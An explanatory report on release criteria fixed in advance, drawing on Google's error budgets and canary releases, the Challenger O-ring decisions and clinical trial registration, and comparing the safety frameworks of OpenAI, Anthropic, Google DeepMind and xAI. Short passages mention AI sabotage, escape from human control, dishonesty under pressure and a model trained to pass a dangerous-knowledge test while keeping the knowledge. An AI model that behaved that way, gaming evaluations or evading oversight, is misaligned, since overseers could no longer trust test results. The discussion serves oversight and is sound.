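# Release criteria fixed in advance for frontier AI models

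## How do software teams decide in advance whether to release?

A release criterion is a condition, written down in advance, that must hold before a product moves to its next stage of use. Companies that run large online services routinely set such conditions. They agree on how many failures their users can tolerate, count the failures, and stop releasing new versions when the count gets too high. Developers of frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) face a similar decision whenever a new model is ready for more people to use. Whether they can use the same method depends on how it works and the assumptions behind it.

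The method is part of site reliability engineering (SRE), a discipline that began at Google more than twenty years ago. Site reliability engineers keep a service running, while product developers write its new features. *AI in SRE*, a 2026 Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, still describes the discipline's core ideas as the industry standard.

When a software team has not agreed on a test for release, its developers may want to ship a new version while its site reliability engineers (SREs), who must respond if it breaks, would rather wait. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, traces this disagreement to incentives, because companies judge developers largely on how fast they deliver and SREs on how reliable the service is. Developers also know more about the work that goes into the code, while SREs know more about the state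 of the live service. Most teams reach an informal compromise on how much to test and how often to release, but they can rarely show that it is the best one available and not just the result of one side's negotiating skill. SREs have reason to worry about new versions. Treynor Sloss (2017), in *Tenets of SRE*, put the share of outages that come from changes to a live system at roughly 70%.

### Objectives and error budgets

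Site reliability engineers try to avoid arguments over whether to release by agreeing on a number beforehand. They start with an indicator, usually the share of events that are good, such as the share of requests that the servers answered successfully. A service level objective (SLO) is the target for that share over a set period, and the error budget is 100% minus the SLO. If the SLO is 99.9% and the service receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, 1,000 of them may fail. Developers may release new versions until 1,000 requests have failed, and then releases stop.

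Google's *Implementing SLOs* gives the example of a mobile phone game that receives 3,663,253 requests in four weeks. The objective is for 97% of them to succeed, which leaves a budget of 109,897 failures. A faulty new version crashes for four hours until engineers withdraw it, causing 14,066 errors, or 13% of the budget. A server failure that takes 20 hours to repair causes 72,000 errors, or 65%. The company has had only one such server failure in five years, but it has two or three bad releases every year. Bad releases therefore use about twice as much of the budget over time, so the engineers should fix the release process first.

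Google argues that a service should be allowed some failures because users would not notice perfect reliability. They reach the service through phones and networks that fail more often than it does; the company measured the background error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%. Each further step in reliability can also cost a hundred times as much as the one before. And since change is the main source of outages, a team that had to avoid every failure could never update its service. Treynor Sloss therefore says teams should spend the budget, ideally all of it, on launching features quickly. The size of the budget should depend on the product and its users. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower availability target than the office software it sold to businesses, because rapid development mattered more for YouTube.

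Three parties have to accept the target. The product manager agrees that anything below it is bad enough to justify engineering time, the developers agree to reduce the risk to users when the budget runs out, and the SREs agree that they can defend the target without exhausting themselves. The count then comes from the monitoring system, which Google calls a neutral third party. When the budget runs low, developers have a reason to test more and release less, because they don't want to stall their next launch. Google says this works only if the SREs have the authority to stop a launch.

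An indicator computed from server logs can also be exact and still miss failures, because it leaves out every request that never reached the server. Google therefore advises teams to check budget losses against support tickets and known outages, citing as an example a day when users filed 40 tickets but the budget showed no loss. Such a mismatch calls for an investigation and perhaps a different indicator.

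### An example policy, clause by clause

The number has little effect until somebody writes down what will follow from it. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) does this in little more than a page, for an imaginary game service whose servers get new code daily and whose phone apps get it weekly.

- **Who agreed.** The heading names an author, a reviewer and an approver, with an approval date of 20 February 2018 and a date for revisiting the policy about a year later. For a real service, Google wants the product manager, the development team and the SREs all to approve.
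- **What halts releases.** If the service has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases until the service is back within its SLO.
- **What is exempt.** Security fixes may still go out, and so may fixes for problems of the highest priority, which engineers label P0 and for which they drop everything else.
- **What the team works on.** If its own bug or procedural error broke the budget, the team must work on reliability. If a company-wide network fault did, it may carry on with features.
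- **When a postmortem is due.** A postmortem is a written analysis of what went wrong. The team owes one whenever a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, which is 200 failures out of the 1,000 in the example above. The postmortem must contain at least one P0 task that addresses the root cause. If one class of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget, a P0 item goes into the plan for the next quarter.
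- **Who settles disputes.** Disagreements about the calculation, or about what the policy requires, go to the chief technology officer.

The halt applies regardless of who was at fault. Fault affects only what the engineers work on while releases are frozen, and Thurgood states that the policy is not a punishment. The policy fixes the window, the count and the consequence in advance, which leaves little to interpret on the day beyond whether a bug deserves the P0 label.

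In practice, teams enforce error budgets less strictly than the written policy requires. If the budget covers a rolling month, one disastrous outage could use it all up and freeze releases for a month. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, concede that a company may find this unacceptable, but say it should at least slow its releases drastically. Freezes also cause problems because developers keep writing features and build up a backlog. Google has learned to expect an unusually bad week after a holiday freeze, when all the delayed changes reach users together. For launches that cannot wait, such as one tied to a conference, the three engineers suggest a "silver bullet", a strictly limited right for product managers to override the freeze. Anyone who uses it has to treat doing so as a failure and write a postmortem.

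Teams can look for gaps in a policy before they need it. *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) tests a Google policy on invented cases, all involving a service with a 99.9% objective whose background errors already use half of its error budget. However, the budget binds a team only as long as its managers support it. A team that repeatedly uses up its budget may loosen the objective, and if the parties cannot agree to enforce a policy they have signed, Google sends them back to the approval stage.

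### Canary rollouts and rollback

An error budget records damage that users have already suffered. To catch a bad version earlier, engineers use a canary rollout, in which they send a small share of traffic to the new version and compare it with the old one before going further. If the comparison goes badly, they return users to the old version, which is called a rollback.

Google's *Canarying Releases* illustrates how trying a new version on a small share of traffic, called a canary, limits failures. A version that fails 20% of its requests causes 20% of all requests to fail if it is released to everyone, but only 1% if it receives 5% of traffic (0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01). Under the budget of 1,000 failures in 1,000,000 requests over four weeks, and assuming that traffic arrives evenly and nothing else breaks, the full release would use up the budget in under three and a half hours. The canary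 would take almost three days, and a three-hour trial would cause about 45 failures.

An overall error rate of 1% can look like ordinary noise even when the canary has a failure rate of 20% and the rest of the service has almost no failures. Engineers therefore have to split the figures by version. All or part of the rest of the service serves as the control group, and it should run at the same time as the canary. If a team replaces the old version on a Monday and compares the results with the weekend's, differences between weekdays and weekends will be mixed with differences between versions.

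*Best practices for configuring canary*, the guidance for the widely used release tool Spinnaker, recommends against comparing the canary with the existing production servers, because those have had time to warm up their caches. It advises starting a fresh copy of the old version alongside the canary, at the same size and with the same kind and amount of traffic, so that only the version and its configuration differ. For experiments on its own fleet, Google chose 1% of machines for each group. Google Cloud explains that larger groups would put the reliability of the whole infrastructure at risk, while smaller ones would yield statistically insignificant data.

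Choosing which metrics to compare takes judgement. Google suggests starting with the indicators behind the SLO and keeping the list to perhaps a dozen at most. For a web service, the best metrics are response codes, which show whether a request succeeded, and latency, the time it took. Processor use is a poor metric because it can rise without any user noticing, and operators learn to ignore or switch off a canary that keeps raising false alarms. Response codes can also mislead, since a 404, which means the server did not find the page, could appear because the new version has stopped serving that page or because somebody posted a misspelt link on a busy forum. Google recommends beginning with a small canary and the most obvious signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, then widening the canary in stages.

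How long a canary trial should run depends on traffic and how often the team releases. A team that releases daily cannot wait a week. The trial still has to include enough varied requests to represent normal use, and preferably some busy hours, because many performance faults appear only under heavy load. Google's automated system needs at least five minutes of data, according to *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018). The suggested starting point for Spinnaker is three hours, split into three one-hour runs, each scored out of 100. A score below 75 fails the canary immediately, and the last run has to reach 95. Teams have to tune these values to their own service, but they do so before they see the result.

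Google's system evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day and returns a pass or a fail, with no measure of confidence. Davidovič and Beyer explain that if it returned a score, each release tool would need its own rule for when to act. The system tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, so a version no worse than a bad predecessor will pass. Google therefore advises teams to check absolute measures such as the SLO as well. The system also sets its baseline for each service from past releases. If a team keeps retrying a version that failed, the system eventually treats the dangerous behaviour as normal and stops flagging it.

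Rollback limits the harm a failed trial can do, and it works best when the old version is still ready to use. In one arrangement, engineers keep two complete copies of the service and undo a release by pointing the traffic back at the old copy. Even a change that looks harmless can cause an outage if engineers skip the trial. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recounts how engineers pushed a caching change to all of YouTube at once, fairly sure that it was safe, and disabled the service for 13 minutes.

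AI-written code is now straining both canary releases and rollbacks. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that engineering organisations aim to quadruple the number of code changes they make, and expect the usual canary waiting times to become a bottleneck. Rolling back to the last good version also becomes riskier when dozens of other changes have followed it, because this may remove a security patch along with the fault. They recommend fast, targeted repairs and switches that turn off a single feature.

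### What the method relies on

All of this works for the mobile game because its failures are frequent enough for a short trial to reveal a change in their rate. At the traffic assumed above, a three-hour canary handles a little over 200 requests, which is enough to expose a version that fails one request in five but would almost certainly miss a fault that affects one in a million.

Software can also count failed requests without anyone judging each case, because each one carries an error code. But in *AI in SRE*, a Google post that accompanied the white paper, Malesevic and Heiser say that a fixed threshold is difficult to define across cloud customers' varied workloads, and that Google is adding systems that look for departures from normal behaviour.

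A control group helps teams tell whether the release caused a failure, but it doesn't always isolate the cause, because the canary and the control often share databases and networks. A bad canary can degrade the control too, and a fault elsewhere can make a sound version look defective.

The budget also assumes that a few failures are tolerable, but many kinds of failure are unacceptable even in small numbers. Google gives the example of an app that stores people's contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to appear, engineers fix the problem while the service runs. If a user sees somebody else's private contacts, Google would consider it appropriate to take the entire service down, whatever the failure rate. Google also notes that its canary arithmetic covers only availability, not incidents such as a data leak. Treynor Sloss writes that 100% is the wrong reliability target for basically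 everything, but lists pacemakers and anti-lock brakes, in which a single failure can kill, as "notable exceptions".

Finally, the harm has to be reversible, or at least stop when the team rolls back the version. A player whose request failed can try again a minute after the rollback, but a rollback can't undo the exposure of someone's address book to a stranger.

Site reliability engineers know that counting failures has limits, and some have turned to the methods of safety engineering. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a chapter on major outages in which no single component fails, and on ways to anticipate them. The chapter opens with a day in 2019 when most Google Maps searches for places in Japan found nothing.

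### The stages of a frontier model's release

A web service usually has one gate, between the test environment and its users, and the canary widens it by degrees. A frontier model may pass several. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. External deployment takes in quite different degrees of access, and separating them gives five stages:

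1. **Research.** The developer trains and tests the model. OpenAI keeps its models in sandboxes at this point, meaning computing environments closed off from other systems.
2. **Staff use**, or internal deployment. The developer's own employees and systems put the model to work, before a public release or without one.
3. **Selected outsiders.** The developer opens the model to chosen groups, such as outside testers or particular customers.
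4. **General hosted access.** The wider public can use the model, which runs on servers that the developer or its partners control.
5. **Open weights.** The developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that training has produced, for anyone to download, run and modify.

A model may stop at any of these stages, and many never reach the fifth. A developer can set a release criterion for each move to the next stage. At every stage up to and including general hosted access, the developer can still cut users off or return them to an older model, but it cannot take back published weights once people have downloaded them.

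## Why fix the criteria before the results are known?

At each of these stages, a developer could run its tests and then decide whether the results were good enough. By then it has spent most of the money, it may have announced a date, and its rivals may be about to release their own models. The drawbacks of a delay are obvious to everyone involved, but the danger of a release is harder to see because tests of a new model seldom give a clear answer, and people who want to release it can usually interpret the results favourably. Managers who would normally ask for evidence that a product is safe may instead ask doubters for evidence that it is dangerous, which the doubters often don't have.

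If a company sets its release criterion before the results are known, nobody knows whose side the results will favour. An engineer who later wants to delay the release can point to a limit that the managers have already accepted. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same order in conventional risk management, where organisations decide at the planning stage how much risk they will accept and later judge their findings against that decision. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) count thresholds for intolerable risk among the few things that might lead an AI company to hold a model back.

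Records from space flight and medicine make it possible to test this argument.

### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard, after a joint in its right booster rocket failed. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, and nobody had expected hot gas to reach them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the history of damage to these rings and the decision to launch.

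Under written rules at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, an unsolved problem in the more serious categories was a "launch constraint" until engineers had fixed it or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. In July 1985, after engineers found that hot gas had burned past the main O-ring in one joint and damaged the backup, booster project manager Lawrence Mulloy imposed such a constraint. He then waived it for every flight that followed, including six in a row before the Challenger disaster. Mulloy testified that a constraint obliged his team to check whether the latest damage was within their experience. In practice, they asked whether the damage was any worse than before, although the written definition required them to ask whether it would happen again.

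The standard had been slipping in this way for years. Engineers had calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. Managers therefore accepted the erosion and kept flying. On the flight that led to the constraint, a ring lost 0.171 inches. The commission found that NASA and Thiokol had responded to damage by raising the amount they considered acceptable. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, said managers lowered their standards because they "got away with it last time", and compared this to Russian roulette.

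NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but officials there never learned of this one. Staff also marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake, and nobody raised it at Challenger's readiness review. Even if the constraint had been properly enforced, it might not have caught the fatal fault. Mulloy had imposed it because of damage to a nozzle joint, and he had placed no constraint on the joints between the booster's segments, one of which failed on Challenger.

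NASA also checked a list of launch commit criteria before lift-off, but none covered the temperature of the joints. On the evening of 27 January, the forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C), and Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Mulloy objected that they were proposing a new criterion "on the eve of launch", after 24 successful flights without it, and that it might delay Challenger until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

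Thiokol's staff left the conference call to talk among themselves. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After about half an hour the company returned to the call and recommended launching. The joint temperature the next morning was 31°F (−1°C).

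Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", but Thiokol could not. Boisjoly had no figures showing how much the cold would increase the risk.

The managers could also interpret the existing evidence favourably. They considered only flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen three incidents in 20 flights at 66°F or above, and damage on all four flights at 63°F or below. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, also disagreed with Mulloy about a written temperature limit. McDonald argued that nobody had qualified the motor for use below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald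 thought this absurd, because such a large mass of propellant would barely cool in several hours of extreme cold.

The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that a written temperature criterion would have stopped the launch. He was speaking with hindsight, but another event that night supports his claim. The weather where ships were waiting to recover the boosters exceeded a written launch criterion. Although that criterion was only advisory, Mulloy telephoned the shuttle programme's manager about it before midnight. He did not mention the O-rings, and he later told the commission that the dispute over them had involved no violation of the launch criteria.

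Thiokol could have proposed a temperature limit months before the Challenger launch. Its bench tests, reported in June 1985, had shown that an O-ring at 50°F failed to spring back against the metal within ten minutes. The case therefore supports setting criteria early, but the waivers show that a written rule achieves little when one project manager can waive it without his superiors knowing.

### Clinical trials before and after registration

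Medical researchers can also be tempted to choose their standard after seeing the results. A trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure, and one of them may improve by chance. If the researchers decide afterwards which outcome matters most, they can report success for a drug that does not work. Regulators and leading journals now require them to name beforehand, in a public registry, the primary outcome by which they will judge the treatment.

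*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | None | All |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |

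Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome, so without registration they might have been able to claim success.

This comparison is observational, and Kaplan and Irvin say it cannot show that registration caused the decline. Registration began for all the trials at about the same time, along with other changes. Kaplan and Irvin found that the later trials were no less likely to use a placebo, so tougher comparison treatments are an unlikely explanation. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new drug to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing its trials. The 8% figure is also based on only two successes. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a 2024 review of 120 very large trials, 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

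Registration did not stop researchers from switching outcomes. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each report with the outcomes named before the trial began, and found undeclared discrepancies in 58. The trials correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals published none, although all five were listed as endorsing a standard that requires authors to declare such changes. The team did not judge whether each discrepancy changed a trial's conclusions, so some may have been harmless.

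They could find the switches only because each trial had a dated record from before it began, and even then the work took one to seven hours per trial. If an AI developer keeps its release criteria private, outsiders have nothing to compare its decision with.

### Time to test frontier models

There is evidence that deadlines are shortening safety tests at AI companies too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, which had once allowed months for safety testing, now gave testers just days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for the later model o3. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), the newspaper had spoken to eight people,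 either OpenAI staff or outside testers, and some worrying capabilities of GPT-4 had been discovered only after two months. Windows Central cited a 2024 account that OpenAI had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before it knew the safety results.

OpenAI disputed the criticism. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told the Financial Times that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI's safety practices were "really rigorous" and that the newspaper's description was not "very fair". OpenAI has since said it gave outside testers early versions of its models, some with fewer safeguards, so they could start work before the final version was ready. But in July 2026, some testers said they were getting far less time before releases, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026),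 while the rising cost of computing power put further pressure on their work.

These accounts show that testers feel rushed, but they don't show that a company lowered a pass mark to meet a date. A shorter test also isn't necessarily worse, since automation may do in days what once took people weeks. A developer could settle part of the dispute by including a minimum testing period in its release criteria, as software teams do when they fix the length of a canary trial before it starts.

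### Gaming, unforeseen hazards and outdated rules

Once people know the criterion, they may find ways to meet it without making anything safer, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. This happened with the O-rings in the space shuttle's booster rockets. In December 1985, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center asked Thiokol, the contractor, to close problem reports that had been open for six months or more. Thiokol requested closure of the O-ring reports, although its engineers were still looking for a repair. Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, told the commission investigating the Challenger accident that he did it because he was asked to.

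An AI developer could likewise train a model to fail a test of dangerous knowledge without removing the knowledge. It can guard against this by keeping the test questions secret from the people who train the model, and by using several measures, as Google does when it checks its error budgets against support tickets. Setting the criteria after the tests would not solve the problem, because the developer could then choose criteria that its model already meets.

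A list of criteria cannot include a hazard that nobody has thought of, and it may discourage people from reporting hazards that aren't on it. On the morning of Challenger's launch, an ice inspection team measured a temperature of about 8°F near the bottom of the right booster but did not report it, because no launch criterion covered surface temperatures. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behaviour, and said that developers must combine testing before release with monitoring and the ability to stop a model or roll it back.

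A general rule can cover some of these gaps. McDonald had assumed NASA would not launch if any part of the shuttle was outside the conditions engineers had qualified it for. Such a rule leaves the burden of proof with those who want to go ahead, even when the danger is new. It is harder to apply to frontier models, because each one is likely to go beyond its predecessors in some respect, and a literal reading would block them all. The developer would have to specify in advance which differences require new evidence.

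Criteria can also become outdated. A threshold may block a harmless model because defences have improved since the developer set it, or pass a dangerous one because the test no longer measures what matters. Mulloy's objection had some force because Thiokol's engineers had based their 53°F threshold on the coldest launch so far, and nobody had established that the danger began there. Newman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety, which makes a dangerous model less likely to pass but delays more harmless ones.

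The editors of Annals of Internal Medicine made a similar complaint about the COMPare project. They argued that researchers often discover they chose a poor outcome, and that naming outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues replied that the reporting standard allows changes as long as authors declare and explain them. They had counted openly declared changes as correct, and they disclosed two outcomes they had added to their own study.

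Release criteria need a stricter rule than disclosure, because a developer that openly changes a threshold after seeing the results may still be reacting to them. It can revise the threshold before testing the next model, giving a date and a reason. If it revises the threshold because a finished model has just crossed it, it is granting that model a waiver. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, since developers test models throughout training and have a fair idea of what the next one will do. Developers could make the difference clearer by applying each new rule only to models whose training has not yet begun. A company can still weaken its rules openly, and Anthropic has retreated from some of its fixed commitments, but advance notice gives outsiders time to object before a launch depends on the change.

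Some model releases may justify an exception to the criteria if it is rare and recorded, like the "silver bullet" for software releases. By contrast, NASA's Lawrence Mulloy waived his own launch constraint before every shuttle flight, and the managers who approved the launches did not know the constraint existed.

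## What launch criteria have frontier labs published?

Several frontier developers have published the conditions under which they consider a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. The documents, usually called safety frameworks, cover only extreme outcomes such as biological attacks, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. A few of the criteria set a numerical threshold, but most describe a dangerous ability in words, and the company's own staff judge whether a new model has it.

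### Capability thresholds, risk thresholds and safety cases

A developer can state a release criterion as a capability threshold, a risk threshold or a safety case. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model crosses a capability threshold if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. A risk threshold limits the probability or expected size of the harm itself. Aviation regulators, for example, require that any failure that could destroy an airliner be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the developer meets the criterion if reviewers find the argument convincing.

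In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because setting a risk threshold requires a company to say how much danger it will accept. For example, a company might decide that a model must not raise the probability of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. But such probabilities are hard to estimate reliably. The researchers therefore advise companies to choose a risk threshold first, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

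OpenAI has only partly specified its launch criteria. It counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but does not say what probability of such harm is acceptable. A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

Safety cases come from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that a safety case must be defensible and applies to deployment in a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why a system poses no unacceptable risk, and notes that deployment can range from providing access through the developer's servers to publishing the weights. An argument that works for a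 hosted model may fail for an open-weight release if it depends on the developer's ability to monitor users and revoke their access.

OpenAI's framework shows what such an argument might contain. To establish that criminals will not use a model to cause severe harm, the company can make one or more of these claims:

- Users cannot get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks.
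- If the model does help, monitors will stop or catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- The people who have access will not misuse it.

OpenAI's framework requires at least one claim about safeguards for each plausible known route to the harm, and evidence for each claim. For a claim that the safeguards resist attack, the evidence could be how much effort hired attackers needed to break through. For a claim that staff catch misuse, it could be how quickly they have detected it in the past. OpenAI also sets an "efficacy threshold", the level of performance each safeguard has to reach. The framework gives examples of what to measure but doesn't include the thresholds themselves.

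### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). In May 2026, OpenAI issued a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

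OpenAI chose these areas using five criteria: the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. Error budgets work worst for harms that meet the last criterion, because rolling back a model can't undo a successful biological attack.

Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. A model can reach Critical by finding previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" and building working attacks on them, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

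If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must protect it against theft during development, add safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access, and add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before staff use it on a large scale. For a High rating in biology, OpenAI requires protection against theft and misuse but sets no condition for staff use. For a High rating in self-improvement, it requires only protection against theft.

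The response to a Critical rating is much stronger. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security controls would be adequate. It had not specified them in April 2025, and expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical rating, for cybersecurity, in September 2026. This kind of criterion fixes the consequence in advance but lets the developer decide later what would allow work to resume, possibly while a valuable model is on hold.

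OpenAI runs automated tests to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, using scores chosen beforehand that it calls "indicative thresholds". This is the part of the framework most like a software team's canary trial, except that the scores only inform the decision instead of settling it. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers the results, how far to trust the tests, and any other evidence. It can rule that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a closer study, such as a laboratory experiment or an outside assessment. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group then reviews a second report on the safeguards and the remaining risk.

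The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members and chair, and they can decide without its participation. The framework states that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Google, by contrast, considers error budgets workable only if its site reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

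OpenAI has some protection against the kind of secrecy that surrounded NASA's launch constraint. It records the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The company also promises to publish its test results and its reasons for major deployments, though it can redact them for safety or to protect its intellectual property.

### Anthropic's strong arguments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, also starts from capability thresholds. Its four thresholds cover known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of such weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and, separately, what it recommends that all frontier developers do. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations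 unilaterally. It attributes this retreat from earlier versions to competition.

Under each recommendation, a developer should "make a strong argument". A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use them. Its developer should then argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the developer's products or by stealing the model's weights. Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, including safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests or outputs. It expects to meet the recommended standard continuously but does not guarantee that it will, because attackers adapt.

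Anthropic's threshold for new types of weapon is based on a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it lets this team create a weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19, without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists the team would need if it had only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI likewise measures help with known weapons against the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline is useful because a developer that compared each model only with the previous one could approve a long series of small increases in danger, much as NASA's managers did with O-ring damage.

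Anthropic does not give a test, explaining that "we cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or on which safeguards will be enough. Its experience with the first version of the policy, which was more specific, supports this to some extent. Anthropic reviewed a year under that version in October 2024, according to the policy's public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). It had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy with others that it thought better. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline because its teams were improving their methods. The policy also called for a safety margin based on a sixfold increase in scale, but in one area Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish this margin, and it had no technique that could predict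 it confidently.

Verbal thresholds have not been easy to apply either. In February 2026, under the previous version of the policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It wrote a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, so that it did not have to rely on that judgement alone.

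A policy that names no tests can keep up with the technology, but it also lets a company choose its tests after it has seen the model. This is like registering a clinical trial without naming its primary outcome. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, which is that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer that outside bodies, probably backed by governments, decide which arguments are adequate.

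For now, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks, and it aims to have independent experts review the reports. In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

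Google DeepMind combines capability thresholds with safety cases. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* describes "critical capability levels" for areas including weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company writes a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before the model's external launch. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, Google DeepMind extended this review to large-scale use by its own staff.

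xAI's criteria are much closer to an SLO. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, the company said it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for dangerous help. It also ruled out deploying a model that lied in half or more of the cases on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. Outsiders can check whether a model meets these thresholds more easily than they can judge whether an argument is strong, but the thresholds are lenient. If a model answered 1 in 20 requests at random, someone who asked 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting an answer.

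| Developer | What it assesses | Number | What crossing the line triggers | Who decides or reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Help with biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Progress at five times the 2024 speed, for Critical self-improvement | High: safeguards that depend on the area. Critical: a halt in development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate, on an internal group's advice; the board can reverse the decision |
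| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help with known and new weapons; potential for sabotage; automation of research | A doubled rate of AI progress, or AI that replaces all its researchers at a competitive cost | Anthropic's planned safeguards and reports; for the whole industry, a strong argument for safety | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, among others | Mostly verbal descriptions | A safety case before external launch | An internal governance body |
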